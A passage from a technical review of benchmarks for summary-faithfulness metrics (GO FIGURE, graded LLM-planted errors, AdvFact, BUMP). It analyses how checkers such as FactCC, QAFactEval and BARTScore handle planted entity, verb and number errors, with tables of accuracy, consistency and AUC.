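Other studies report better results for FEQA. Durmus and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.26 with human faithfulness scores on XSum, where a good metric should correlate positively. *Just ClozE!* found correlations between 0.15 and 0.32 on three labelled sets of BBC summaries, and between 0.44 and 0.56 on three from CNN/Daily Mail. So 0.04 isn't a fair summary of how FEQA does on natural errors, though even the better XSum figures are far weaker than its smooth decline on planted errors would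 suggest.

Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the test is good at finding weak metrics, because metrics that fail on planted errors also fail on real summaries. They also conclude that human labels are still necessary, because FEQA, BLANC-Help and BERTScore all pass the test with planted errors but sometimes score generated text higher when it contains more errors.

The second conclusion has better support. The evidence for the first is that the three metrics that failed on XSum's planted errors (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLANC-Tune) have human correlations between 0.00 and 0.07, while five of the seven that passed have correlations between −0.10 and −0.17. This pattern fits the conclusion, but none of the three correlations is distinguishable from zero, and neither are most of the others. The planted result is a stronger reason to reject ROUGE-1, since a faithfulness metric shouldn't give a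 summary credit for the word "not" just because it appears somewhere in the article.

### Graded errors in longer answers

*Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, EvalLLM workshop, 2025) applies a graded test to newer metrics. An expanded English version, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), reports the same experiments. The texts are answers to 100 questions people typed into Google, and the metrics compare each answer with a reference answer, which serves as the source.

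For each question, a language model paraphrases the reference answer to make version A0. A program then makes four increasingly wrong versions:

1. It parses A0 and marks phrases that carry facts, such as dates, numbers, objects and modifiers. It leaves grammatical subjects alone.
2. It drops any phrase that shares a content word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top 80% or so.
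4. The program divides these into four groups, each a mixture of more and less important phrases.
5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong alternatives. Each version builds on the last, so A4 contains the changes from all four groups.

In one answer, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776 in A1 and to August 5, 1781 in A2. By A4, the answer also has the colonies freeing themselves from Spanish rule.

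Six open-weight language models scored each answer with a whole number from 1 to 5. The alternative was a metric from RAGAS, a software package for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents. The metric splits the two answers being compared into single claims, checks each answer's claims against the other answer, and calculates an F1 score. Gharsallah and colleagues also built a cheaper variant that uses an open-weight model to split the text and an NLI classifier to check the claims.

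| Method | Language model | Pearson's r | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Five smaller models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.81 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting and NLI | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Splitting and NLI | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Kendall's tau compares answers two at a time and measures how often the scores put them in the right order. Five versions of an answer make ten pairs, and a metric that gets one pair wrong scores −0.8 instead of −1. The figures are based on 500 answers and come with confidence intervals, so they are much more reliable than a correlation over three averages.

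The methods that split answers into claims did better than the judges, and not only because RAGAS used a different language model. Llama 3.3 70B went from −0.74 as a judge to −0.83 when it only split the text and the NLI classifier gave the verdicts.

The comparison still favours claim-splitting, because the test defines its levels by how many facts have changed, and these metrics count wrong facts. RAGAS's average score falls from about 1 to 0.2 as the program replaces about 80% of the marked facts, which Gharsallah and colleagues take as confirmation that it works. The judges were instead told to score whether an answer covers the "essential points" and to treat imprecision lightly if it doesn't affect the overall understanding. When the question is who the United States won its independence from, the answer remains Britain until A4. When the question is who breaks a tie in the US Senate,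 the answer is the vice president in all five versions, because the program never edits subjects. A judge that gave those versions similar scores would count as insensitive on this test, though it might be following its instructions well.

Some of the planted errors are also flawed. In A1 of the Senate answer, "a total of 264 times" becomes "approximately 264 times", which is vaguer but still supported. In an answer about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", Henry Bishop replaces the composer, Stephen Foster, but the next sentence still reads "Foster composed the song", so a checker can spot the contradiction without the reference.

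Two evaluators compared the program's versions with an expert's on 20 questions, without knowing which was which. Their combined verdict was a tie for 82.5% of the 80 altered pairs. But they judged which version suited its level better, not whether every change was an error, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.11).

Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, combined a graded test with expert ratings of natural errors. They used a language model to plant one, two or "multiple" errors in radiologists' reports on chest CT scans, and measured how far eight metrics fell. With multiple errors, GREEN, a metric designed for radiology, fell by 0.61 and F1-RadGraph by 0.40, while BERTScore fell by 0.02. (BERTScore's bounds on news were so close together that 0.02 may be less negligible than it looks, but the study has no unrelated report to compare it with.)

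Clinical experts then rated 175 machine-written reports on which the metrics disagreed. GREEN's scores correlated best with the experts' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.70, followed by F1-RadGraph at 0.53. BERTScore and the three word-overlap metrics ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. The two metrics most sensitive to planted errors were also the two that best matched the experts' ratings. The planted errors were mostly negations and confusions of left and right, and nobody independently checked that the language model had made them correctly.

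## AdvFact: how checkers handle changed verbs, numbers and entities

The AdvFact benchmark counts a checker's individual verdicts for each type of edit, whereas *GO FIGURE* tracked a metric's average score as errors accumulated. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) built AdvFact in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* by editing claims in four ways, and ran six checkers on the results. The type of edit made the most difference to FactCC, which caught most of the changed names but missed most of the changed verbs.

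### From FactCC's mistakes to four edits

Chen and colleagues chose their edits by studying FactCC's mistakes on real summaries. FactCC had misjudged 70 of the 503 sentences that Kryściński and colleagues labelled, and 84 of the 504 in another labelled set. Chen and colleagues read 140 of these misjudged sentences and assigned at least one cause to each mistake.

The most common cause, at 31%, was a missing detail. For example, FactCC rejected a summary that called Phil Rudd simply "Rudd", where the article introduces him as AC/DC's drummer. Different names for the same person accounted for 17%, and complex rewording for 12%. Another 12% involved a changed verb, adjective or common noun. In one of these cases, a Japanese court had halted plans to restart two nuclear reactors, and FactCC accepted a summary saying the court ordered the restart. About 10% of the causes were wrong human labels,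 so those verdicts weren't mistakes. Only 1% involved working out a number or date.

Chen and colleagues turned four causes into automatic edits: missing details, names for the same person, changed words, and changed numbers. The last row of the table uses the warehouse sentence, and the other examples come from the paper.

| Edit | Original | Unfaithful version | Faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|
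| Antonym | waited for the show to "commence" | "end" | None |
| Number | a picture taken "in october 2002" | "in 2011" | "before May, 2003" |
| Entity | "isaiah washington" tweeted | "michelle williams" | "isaiah" |
| Pruning | sold the warehouse "in March 2021" | None | Phrase deleted |

The antonyms come from WordNet and replace only verbs and adjectives. The program doesn't substitute synonyms, because they can also change the meaning. To make an unfaithful entity edit, it replaces a name with another of the same type from the article or changes part of a person's name. To make an unfaithful number edit, it replaces a number with another from the article or adds words such as "after" or "more than".

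Pruning deletes a clause or a prepositional phrase, on the assumption that the source still supports the rest. This assumption usually holds, but it fails for a sentence such as "Halden will buy the warehouse if the bank agrees", where deleting the condition leaves an unsupported claim.

The program applied each edit to six sets of claims, producing 24 test sets. One set contains sentences copied from news articles, and another contains human-written reference summaries. The other four contain machine summaries that people had already labelled, three of CNN and Daily Mail articles and one of the BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used. The sets differ greatly in how much they reword the source. In the BBC summaries, 99% of three-word sequences don't appear in the article.

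To check the edits, Chen and colleagues examined 50 random examples of each type:

| Edit | Correct label | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 90% | 84% |
| Number | 98% | 90% |
| Entity | 96% | 92% |
| Pruning | 90% | 82% |

If 10% of the antonym labels are wrong, a perfect checker would score only about 90% on those sets. A correctly labeled edit can also be a poor test. One of the paper's examples changes "the white house" to "the black house", which a checker could reject without seeing the article.

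Clean edits can be harder to make in languages other than English. For *Halluverse-M^3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant errors in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. In Hindi and Turkish, edits that changed the relation between entities were often ungrammatical, so annotators rejected many of them.

### Changed verbs and changed names

FactCC's accuracy on the 503 sentences from the original FactCC study is 86.08%. It rises to 86.59% after entity edits but falls to 12.99% after antonym edits. The table shows the results for all six checkers on these sentences, rounded to whole percentages. The last two rows show what a checker would score if it always gave the same answer.

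| Checker | Unedited | Antonym | Entity | Number | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 86% | 13% | 87% | 55% | 75% |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 80% | 34% | 36% | 23% | 88% |
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI | 83% | 17% | 35% | 31% | 92% |
| ELECTRA trained on MNLI | 69% | 46% | 42% | 39% | 69% |
| DAE | 72% | 24% | 35% | 35% | 69% |
| FEQA | 78% | 29% | 50% | 42% | 70% |
| Always "consistent" | 88% | 0% | 27% | 20% | 100% |
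| Always "inconsistent" | 12% | 100% | 73% | 80% | 0% |

The entity and antonym figures aren't directly comparable, because the entity set contains 118 faithful and 322 unfaithful claims, while all 670 claims in the antonym set are unfaithful. But this difference can't explain the gap between FactCC's results on the two sets. FactCC made 59 mistakes on the entity set, so even if all of them were missed errors, it caught 263 of the 322 wrong names (82%). It caught 87 of the 670 antonyms (13%).

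A simple explanation is that the method used to create FactCC's training data swapped names but never replaced a main verb. The back-translated paraphrases may have worsened the problem. In the FactCC team's example, badges that a department had "handed out" become badges "issued", and the label is "consistent". A changed verb in the training data was therefore more likely to indicate a faithful claim than an error.

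FactCC's result on numbers falls between the two. Its training data included plain number swaps, but not added phrases such as "more than" or correct rewordings such as "before May, 2003".

The other five checkers do much worse on both entity and antonym edits than on unedited sentences. The accuracy of BERT trained on MNLI falls from 80% to 36% on entity edits and 34% on antonym edits. As in the FactCC study, the three MNLI models were trained without neutral examples.

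DAE is an entailment checker that judges each grammatical link between two words, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and averages the results. Chen and colleagues note that averaging biases DAE towards rating text "consistent". In a long sentence, one wrong verb affects only a few links.

FEQA, the question-answering metric, is somewhat better at catching wrong names than wrong verbs. It caught 29% of the antonyms and at least 32% of the wrong names. The 32% is a minimum because it assumes that FEQA judged every faithful claim in the entity set correctly. *GO FIGURE* also found FEQA more sensitive to entities. The label mix makes it impossible to tell which kind of error the other four checkers catch more often.

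FactCC remains good at catching changed names on all six sets of claims, with an accuracy of 81% to 87% after entity edits. Its accuracy on antonyms varies much more, from 13% to 65%, but the higher figures partly reflect false alarms. On sentences copied word for word from the article, FactCC rejects 35% of the versions with an antonym, but it also rejects 27% of the unedited copies, perhaps because BERT processes only the start of a long article. Antonyms raise the rejection rate by only about seven points, and by between two and nine points across all six checkers. These comparisons are approximate, because a sentence with several suitable words appears more than once in the antonym set.

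Later results also suggest that the gap between verbs and names is specific to FactCC. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) introduced SummEdits, a benchmark of summaries that ChatGPT edited and people then labelled. The paper reported results by error type for 13 checkers, which didn't include FactCC. Average balanced accuracy was 61.4% on changed entities and 62.9% on antonyms, while GPT-4 scored 82.2% and 81.3%. Inserted negations were easier to detect, at 69.7% on average and 92.7% for GPT-4.

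The SummEdits categories overlap, which could hide a small difference. About 78% of the unfaithful summaries contain a changed entity or phrase and 48% contain an antonym, so at least a quarter contain both. But an overlap of this size is unlikely to hide a gap as large as FactCC's.

### Test sets with only one right answer

AdvFact's results are easy to misread because some of its test sets contain only one label. Every claim in an antonym set is unfaithful, so a checker scores 100% by always answering "inconsistent" and 0% by always answering "consistent". These scores are reversed in the pruning sets, where every claim is faithful.

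The paper reports each result mainly as a change from the unedited set, which makes the problem worse. On FactCC's test sentences, a checker that ignores the claim and always answers "consistent" would lose 88 points after antonym edits, and one that always answers "inconsistent" would gain 88.

This also explains why accuracy sometimes rises after an error is planted. On the reference summaries, which people wrote largely in their own words, FactCC scores 41% before editing and 63% with antonyms. The benchmark treats all unedited summaries as faithful, so FactCC wrongly rejects 59% of them. With antonyms it rejects 63%, and every rejection now counts as correct. Accuracy therefore rises by 23 points, although the rejection rate rises by only about 4. Chen and colleagues also attribute the rise to FactCC's tendency to reject heavily reworded claims.

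FEQA has the highest accuracy of the six checkers on the BBC summaries, 92%. But about 92% of those summaries are unfaithful, so always answering "inconsistent" would do slightly better. FEQA accepts only 5 of the 118 pruned versions, although all of them are faithful.

A fairer measure averages a checker's accuracy on an antonym set and on the pruning set made from the same sentences. This average is the checker's balanced accuracy on the two sets together, so a checker that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. On FactCC's test sentences, BERT trained on MNLI scores 61% and FactCC scores 44%. FactCC does worse than guessing because it accepts more of the claims with antonyms (87%) than of the pruned ones (75%). The measure is crude because the two sets use different edits.

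In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) tested language models on 2,121 unfaithful and 2,120 faithful summaries. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 87.2% of the unfaithful summaries, more than any other model they tested. But its accuracy on the whole benchmark was 53.7%, which implies it also flagged about 80% of the faithful summaries.

### Training on the same edits

Chen and colleagues then tried to repair FactCC. They retrained it on half of its original data, with and without 34,912 new examples made by AdvFact's editing program. They put the original data at more than 100 million examples, but Kryściński and colleagues count only about a million. By the smaller count, the new examples added about 7% to the training data. The table again shows accuracy on FactCC's test sentences.

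| Training data | Unedited | Antonym | Entity | Number | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original data | 86% | 13% | 87% | 55% | 75% |
| Half | 88% | 9% | 82% | 52% | 86% |
| Half, plus AdvFact's edits | 88% | 80% | 87% | 87% | 97% |

With the added examples, accuracy on antonyms rises from 8.96% to 80.45%, not far below the limit of about 90% set by the noisy labels. The checker also accepts more of the pruned claims, so it hasn't simply learned to reject more claims. Its accuracy on antonyms is at least 80% in every set of claims, including the BBC summaries.

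Accuracy on the unedited sentences falls from 88.27% to 88.07%, a difference of one sentence in 503. On the other three sets of machine summaries, the added examples raise accuracy by one to four points. The gains on antonyms range from 33 to 71 points across the six sets.

Changed verbs, adjectives and nouns caused only 12% of the errors in the original error analysis, or about 19 cases among roughly 1,000 sentences. Even a checker that handled every such change correctly could gain only about two points on real summaries, so the small effect there doesn't prove that the repair failed.

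A further experiment fits the idea that FactCC had learned to treat changed verbs as harmless. Chen and colleagues added reference summaries to the training data as faithful claims, along with versions containing FactCC's original kinds of error. This lowered accuracy on antonyms on all six sets, for example from 9% to 5% on FactCC's test sentences. More examples of correct rewording, without any examples of wrong verbs, apparently made the checker even more likely to accept a changed verb.

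### Learning the meaning or learning the edit

The repaired checker may have learned to compare the verb in a claim with the verb in the source. It may also have learned to recognise this program's edits. The same rules and antonym list produced the training and test examples, so a checker could do well by memorising pairs such as "commence" and "end", or by noticing odd phrases such as "the black house". Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a checker could find the edits from the claims alone, as Utama and colleagues later did for FactCC's training data.

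Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, offer a way to interpret such repairs. They take a model that fails a special test, train it a little more on examples from that test, and retest it on both that test and the original one. If the model then does well on both, the problem was probably a gap in its training data. If it still fails the special test, the weakness is probably in the model.

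One of their NLI models needed fine-tuning on only 100 examples to recover more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost when irrelevant negations were added. Fine-tuning barely helped with spelling errors. By this standard, FactCC's trouble with antonyms came from a gap in its training data. Chen and colleagues retrained FactCC from the start instead of briefly fine-tuning it, but it also improved after training on examples of the edit it had missed.

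Closing a gap doesn't show that a model has learned the skill the test is named after. On a test of numerical reasoning, Liu and colleagues' model closed the gap after 100 examples, although it got worse at the original task. They found that three simple rules got over 80% of that test right. For instance, claims containing "more than" or "less than" were nearly always neutral. They also warn that training on a test with only one label may just teach the model to give that label. AdvFact avoids this problem because it mixes antonym examples, which are all unfaithful, with pruned ones, which are all faithful.

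The pruned BBC summaries cast doubt on the repair. The repaired checker accepts 97% of pruned claims on FactCC's test sentences but only 46% on the BBC set, down from 51% without the added examples. That drop is only six of 118 claims, but there is clearly no improvement. The checker seems to have learned that a missing phrase is harmless when the rest of the claim stays close to the article's wording, but not when the claim is heavily reworded.

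Testing a checker on one edit after training it on another gives a more direct answer. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) did this for changes that keep a quantity the same, such as rewriting 95 °C as 368.15 K. A checker trained to find errors in scientific claims accepted only 36.5% of these conversions. Training on more conversions, made by the same code as the test, raised this to 98.2%.

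That training also raised accuracy on numbers rewritten in scientific notation from 68% to 96%. But training on scientific notation raised accuracy on unit conversions only to about 50%. Training on a third kind of rewrite, which replaces words such as "higher" with "elevated", lowered accuracy on scientific notation to 28%. The notation test had only 25 items, so its figures are rough. Even so, training on one kind of edit can raise accuracy on another, do little for it or lower it.

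For AdvFact, a comparable test would use verb changes that aren't WordNet antonyms, such as "sold" to "leased", and harmless ones, such as "sold" to "transferred". A checker that rejects "leased" and accepts "transferred" must be comparing meanings to some extent. One that rejects both may only have learned that a changed verb is suspicious. Later studies of harmless edits test for this mistake.

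Some later training methods include wrong verbs from the start. *AMRFact* (2023) represents a summary as a graph of its events and participants, changes the graph and turns it back into a sentence. Its edits include replacing a predicate, usually a verb, with its antonym, adding or removing a negation, and changing entities.

By contrast, Thorat and colleagues considered antonyms too easy for testing language models. They had GPT-4 Turbo sort the edits in their benchmark and removed every antonym, number and date change as trivial. The SummEdits results give this choice only limited support, since GPT-4 had scored about the same on antonyms as on changed entities, which Thorat and colleagues kept.

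## BUMP: human-written pairs that differ by one error

AdvFact's editing program produced some odd phrases and wrong labels. For BUMP, Ma and colleagues paid people to write the errors instead. Each of the benchmark's 889 pairs consists of a reference summary from the CNN/Daily Mail collection and a copy to which a crowd worker added one error. Workers were told which type of error to add in 693 pairs and could choose the type in the other 196.

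In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had already argued for editing examples by hand. A rule that reliably turns a correct example into an incorrect one usually needs a model that can already do the task, which in faithfulness checking would be the checker that researchers are trying to build. Gardner and colleagues also advise against letting a model guide the edits, because the test would then target that model's particular weaknesses.

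Editing by hand isn't especially slow. Ma and colleagues paid $0.50 per edit, which worked out at $15 an hour, so each edit took about two minutes. Seo and colleagues needed twice as long to label one existing claim, though the two minutes don't include the time Ma and colleagues spent checking every edit.

Workers had to keep the text fluent and the error plausible. They could write that the FDA "rejected" a vaccine, but not that it had "eaten" one. One of the sample edits that Ma and colleagues showed the workers breaks this rule. It says the footballer Ashley Young "purchased" Manchester United, when he had joined the club from Aston Villa. A checker could reject that claim without the article.

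### Seven types of error

For the prescribed errors, Ma and colleagues took 100 summaries and asked for seven edits of each, one for each type of error. They adapted the types from Pagnoni and colleagues' scheme. A predicate error changes what happened, usually by changing a verb. An entity error changes who or what was involved, and a circumstance error changes when, where or for how long. The wrong material for any of these can come from the article (intrinsic) or from elsewhere (extrinsic), which makes six types. The seventh is the coreference error, in which a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. Ma and colleagues didn't split this type because it is often unclear whether a wrong pronoun comes from the article.

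In the table, the source reports that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. It also mentions the steps scientists took to produce the vaccine and the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine. Most of the examples come from the workers' instructions or from Pagnoni and colleagues, but the change to 2017 is invented.

| Type | Example | Prescribed pairs | Freestyle pairs |
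|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic predicate | "approved" → "produced" | 116 | 17 |
| Extrinsic predicate | "approved" → "rejected" | 76 | 28 |
| Intrinsic entity | "Ebola" → "COVID-19" | 128 | 28 |
| Extrinsic entity | "Ebola" → "SARS" | 115 | 62 |
| Intrinsic circumstance | "2019" → "2014" | 82 | 22 |
| Extrinsic circumstance | "2019" → "2017" | 78 | 33 |
| Coreference | "scientists say" → "they say", with nobody for "they" to refer to | 98 | 1 |
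| Other | None | 0 | 5 |

In BUMP, "entity" covers more than it does in FactCC or AdvFact. Attributes and quantities belong to the entity they describe, so changing "homegrown players" to "foreign players" counts as an entity error, and so does changing the value of a drug haul. "Intrinsic" is also broad, because an error counts as intrinsic even if the article only implies the wrong material. In one sample edit, three players who "left" a club become players who "joined" it. Ma and colleagues call this intrinsic because the article says that another player "moved to" the club.

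Workers found these distinctions hard to apply. Ma and colleagues relabelled 16% of the prescribed edits because the error didn't match the type they had requested. Some workers treated quantities as circumstances. Others were asked for an extrinsic error but used a word that was in the article, which is one reason the table has more intrinsic than extrinsic predicate errors. Gardner and colleagues had recommended that a dataset's authors write the edits themselves, since they understand the categories best.

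The 16% counts edits that produced the wrong type of error, not edits that produced no error, and at least one published example looks like the second kind. An article describes floods in St Louis as storms "pummeled" the central United States. The reference summary says that St Louis "was hit Tuesday by flash floods", and the worker's version says "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods". Ma and colleagues relabelled this from an extrinsic to an intrinsic predicate error, but it reads like a headline with the same meaning. If so, a good metric need not score either version higher.

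A language model could now check edits much more cheaply than people, but recent evidence suggests that this would distort a benchmark. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested three current models on pairs of sentences that differ in grammar. In 19 of 348 English pairs, at most half of the human judges preferred the sentence labeled correct. When choosing between the two sentences, the models caught 9% to 20% of these doubtful pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%.

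Their other mistakes favoured the models under test. Tang and Qu used one of those models to rate every sentence and flag pairs for removal. Among pairs that people judged sound, ten smaller models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest, so removing the flagged pairs raised their scores. Faithfulness errors may differ from grammatical ones in this respect, but the same risk exists if the model used to filter a test has the same weaknesses as the models being tested.

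### Consistency and ROC AUC

Ma and colleagues ran 12 metrics on both members of each pair and summarised the scores in two ways. Let sᵢ be a metric's score for the faithful summary in pair i, sᵢ′ its score for the edited copy, and n the number of pairs. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the faithful member scores higher:

consistency = (number of pairs i with sᵢ > sᵢ′) / n

ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary outscores a randomly chosen unfaithful one, even if they summarise different articles:

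AUC = (number of combinations i, j with sᵢ > sⱼ′) / n²

A tie counts as half a success in the AUC and as a failure in the consistency score. A metric that guesses at random and produces no ties scores 50% on both.

Suppose a metric scores three pairs (0.9, 0.8), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.1), with the faithful member first. The faithful member scores higher in every pair, so the metric's consistency is 100%. For the AUC, 0.9 is higher than all three unfaithful scores, 0.5 is higher than two and 0.2 is higher than one. The faithful score is therefore higher in six of the nine combinations, which gives an AUC of 0.67.

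Consistency matters for ranking, for example when a system writes two summaries of the same article and must keep the better one. This metric would rank every pair correctly. AUC matters for flagging unfaithful summaries one at a time, using a fixed threshold. If summaries scoring below 0.45 are flagged, the metric catches the unfaithful ones with 0.4 and 0.1, misses the one with 0.8 and wrongly flags the faithful one with 0.2. No threshold gets more than four of the six summaries right.

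A model can also be better at ranking sentences by faithfulness than at detecting an unfaithful one. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023), ChatGPT sometimes accepted an unfaithful sentence when judging it alone, but picked the faithful version when given both. Many of the test's errors were small, such as a missing "half of".

Gardner and colleagues define a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which gives credit only if a model labels every member of a set correctly. In the example, an alarm threshold of 0.45 gets both members right in only one of the three pairs. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) applies the paired design to question-answering models. Its benchmark keeps the question fixed and changes key information in the source, to test whether the model stops answering once the source no longer contains the answer.

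### The best ranker and the best detector

Most of the 12 metrics have appeared in earlier experiments. Among the others, QuestEval and Q² use question answering, BLEU measures word overlap, and BLEURT rates the general quality of a text. Every metric compared the summary with the article. The table gives percentages.

| Metric | Consistency, prescribed | AUC, prescribed | Consistency, freestyle | AUC, freestyle |
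|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 57.4 |
| CoCo | 90.8 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 54.5 |
| DAE | 87.9 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 | 85.7 | 71.2 |
| BERTScore | 81.4 | 55.0 | 82.1 | 54.1 |
| QuestEval | 78.6 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 57.4 |
| BLEURT | 74.5 | 55.1 | 77.6 | 52.6 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 | 73.0 | 56.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2 | 53.2 | 68.9 | 54.0 |
| BLEU | 66.1 | 50.6 | 66.8 | 50.3 |
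| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 61.3 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 | 48.0 | 51.5 |

BARTScore is the best at ranking, though Yuan and Neubig (2021) designed it to measure the quality of generated text in general. QAFactEval is the best at telling faithful from unfaithful summaries across articles, and is the only metric that does well at both.

BARTScore's formula helps to explain its uneven results. The metric uses the summarisation model BART to calculate how probable each token of the summary is, given the article and the tokens before it, and then averages the logarithms. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives it as

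BARTScore = (1/N) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, r)

where y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the summary and r is the text it should match, here the article. Suppose a 50-token summary averages −1.00, and an edit lowers the logarithm for one token from −2 to −8. The average falls by 6/50, to −1.12. This small drop is enough to rank the pair correctly, because the other 49 tokens hardly change. But a faithful summary of another article might average −1.80 because its author reworded more, and then the edited summary outscores it. Differences in wording between summaries swamp the effect of a single error.

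CoCo similarly has high consistency and a low AUC. It also uses the probability of the summary, measuring how much that probability falls when the relevant information is missing from the article.

Q² has nearly the opposite profile, with the second-highest AUC on the prescribed errors and the second-lowest consistency. Tied scores are a likely reason. If none of its questions covers the changed word, both summaries in a pair can get the same score, which counts as a failure in consistency but as half a success in AUC.

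FactCC ranks only 59.5% of the prescribed pairs correctly and 48.0% of the freestyle ones, no better than guessing. It ranked 70% of the items correctly in the FactCC team's own ranking test, where each source and each claim was a single sentence. In BUMP, it had to judge whole summaries against whole articles. *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives the average length of BUMP's articles as 686, so many of them exceed FactCC's limit of 512 tokens.

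### Changed predicates and changed entities

Each reference summary received an edit of every type, so differences between the types can't come mainly from the choice of articles. The table shows consistency on the prescribed errors, along with the average over all 12 metrics.

| Type | Average | BARTScore | QAFactEval | ROUGE-2 | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic predicate | 68.5 | 96.6 | 79.3 | 51.7 | 61.2 |
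| Extrinsic predicate | 75.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| Intrinsic entity | 78.6 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 65.6 | 75.8 |
| Extrinsic entity | 86.4 | 97.4 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Intrinsic circumstance | 71.2 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Extrinsic circumstance | 77.6 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Coreference | 74.8 | 86.7 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 46.9 |

ROUGE-2 is consistent on 86.1% of the extrinsic entity errors but only 51.7% of the intrinsic predicate errors. It measures the share of the summary's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the article. When "Claire Nugent and Nigel Morter" becomes "Tim Horton and Nigel Morter", the summary loses matching pairs such as "Claire Nugent", so its score falls. But a summary's verb is often reworded from the article, so the pairs containing it may not have matched before the edit. Replacing the verb then doesn't lower the score, and if the new verb comes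 from the article, the score can even rise. BLEU is consistent on only 39.7% of the intrinsic predicate errors.

Question-answering metrics are also weaker on predicates, probably because their questions, like FEQA's, are about names and noun phrases rather than verbs. Q² is consistent on 75.0% of intrinsic entity errors and 49.1% of intrinsic predicate errors. BARTScore, which uses the probability of every token, is slightly more consistent on intrinsic predicate errors than on intrinsic entity errors. So verbs are harder for only some metric designs.

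SummaC's low result on coreference, 46.9%, is unsurprising, because it judges each summary sentence separately.

Xu and colleagues later asked language models to name the types of natural errors in summaries of conversations. The models did best on entity errors here too. GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, had an F1 of 60.4% for entity errors, 34.4% for predicate errors, 18.2% for circumstance errors and 10.0% for coreference errors. Naming an error's type is harder than noticing the error, so the low figures don't mean that GPT-4o failed to notice most of the errors. Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on BUMP and other labelled datasets, and its F1 for coreference errors was 28.9%.

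### What people write when nobody prescribes the error

For the freestyle pairs, Ma and colleagues drew another random sample of 100 summaries and hired workers who hadn't seen the seven types. Three of the published examples set a freestyle edit beside a prescribed edit of the same summary:

| Original wording | Prescribed edit | Metrics that ranked it correctly | Freestyle edit | Metrics that ranked it correctly |
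|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building's "communal elevator shaft" | "communal staircase" | 9 of 12 | "private elevator shaft" | 4 of 12 |
| Claire Nugent switches on "an old record player like in the 60s" | Nugent becomes "Tim Horton" | 11 of 12 | "a black and white TV" | 4 of 12 |
| Jordan Henderson "has signed" a new deal and "has urged" a team-mate to follow | "has discouraged" | 12 of 12 | "is considering signing" | 8 of 12 |

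The article about the burglary says that several businesses use the lift but doesn't call it communal, so a checker has to infer that it isn't private. A black and white television suits a woman who likes to live in the 1960s, so the phrase doesn't seem out of place. Even BARTScore ranked these two pairs wrongly, presumably because the new words are likely in their context. In the third example, Henderson has committed himself to the club, so he is no longer considering it. The article contains the words "signing a new deal", but they describe what he wants his team-mate to do.

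Ma and colleagues chose these examples to show how freestyle edits can be harder, but the overall difference is smaller. Average consistency over the 12 metrics is 76.3% on the prescribed errors and 74.8% on the freestyle ones. These averages understate the difference because extrinsic entity errors, the easiest type when prescribed, make up 32% of the freestyle pairs and 17% of the prescribed ones. Average consistency is 86.4% on prescribed extrinsic entity errors and 77.0% on freestyle ones, and for intrinsic entity errors it falls from 78.6% to 66.1%. Workers told to produce an entity error may often have made the easiest edit, swapping a name. The other types show no such pattern, though with as few as 17 freestyle pairs per type, only a large difference would be visible.

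### Difficulty and realism

*TRUE* (2022) compares metrics on labelled datasets, including QAGS-C, a set of model-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Like BUMP, QAGS-C has roughly equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries. Most AUC scores are between 70% and 84% on QAGS-C and between 50% and 70% on BUMP.

| Metric | AUC on QAGS-C | AUC on BUMP, prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 83.5 | 64.2 |
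| SummaC | 80.9 | 55.9 |
| BARTScore | 80.9 | 60.1 |
| FactCC | 76.4 | 57.2 |
| BLEURT | 71.6 | 55.1 |
| BERTScore | 69.1 | 55.0 |
| QuestEval | 64.2 | 62.0 |

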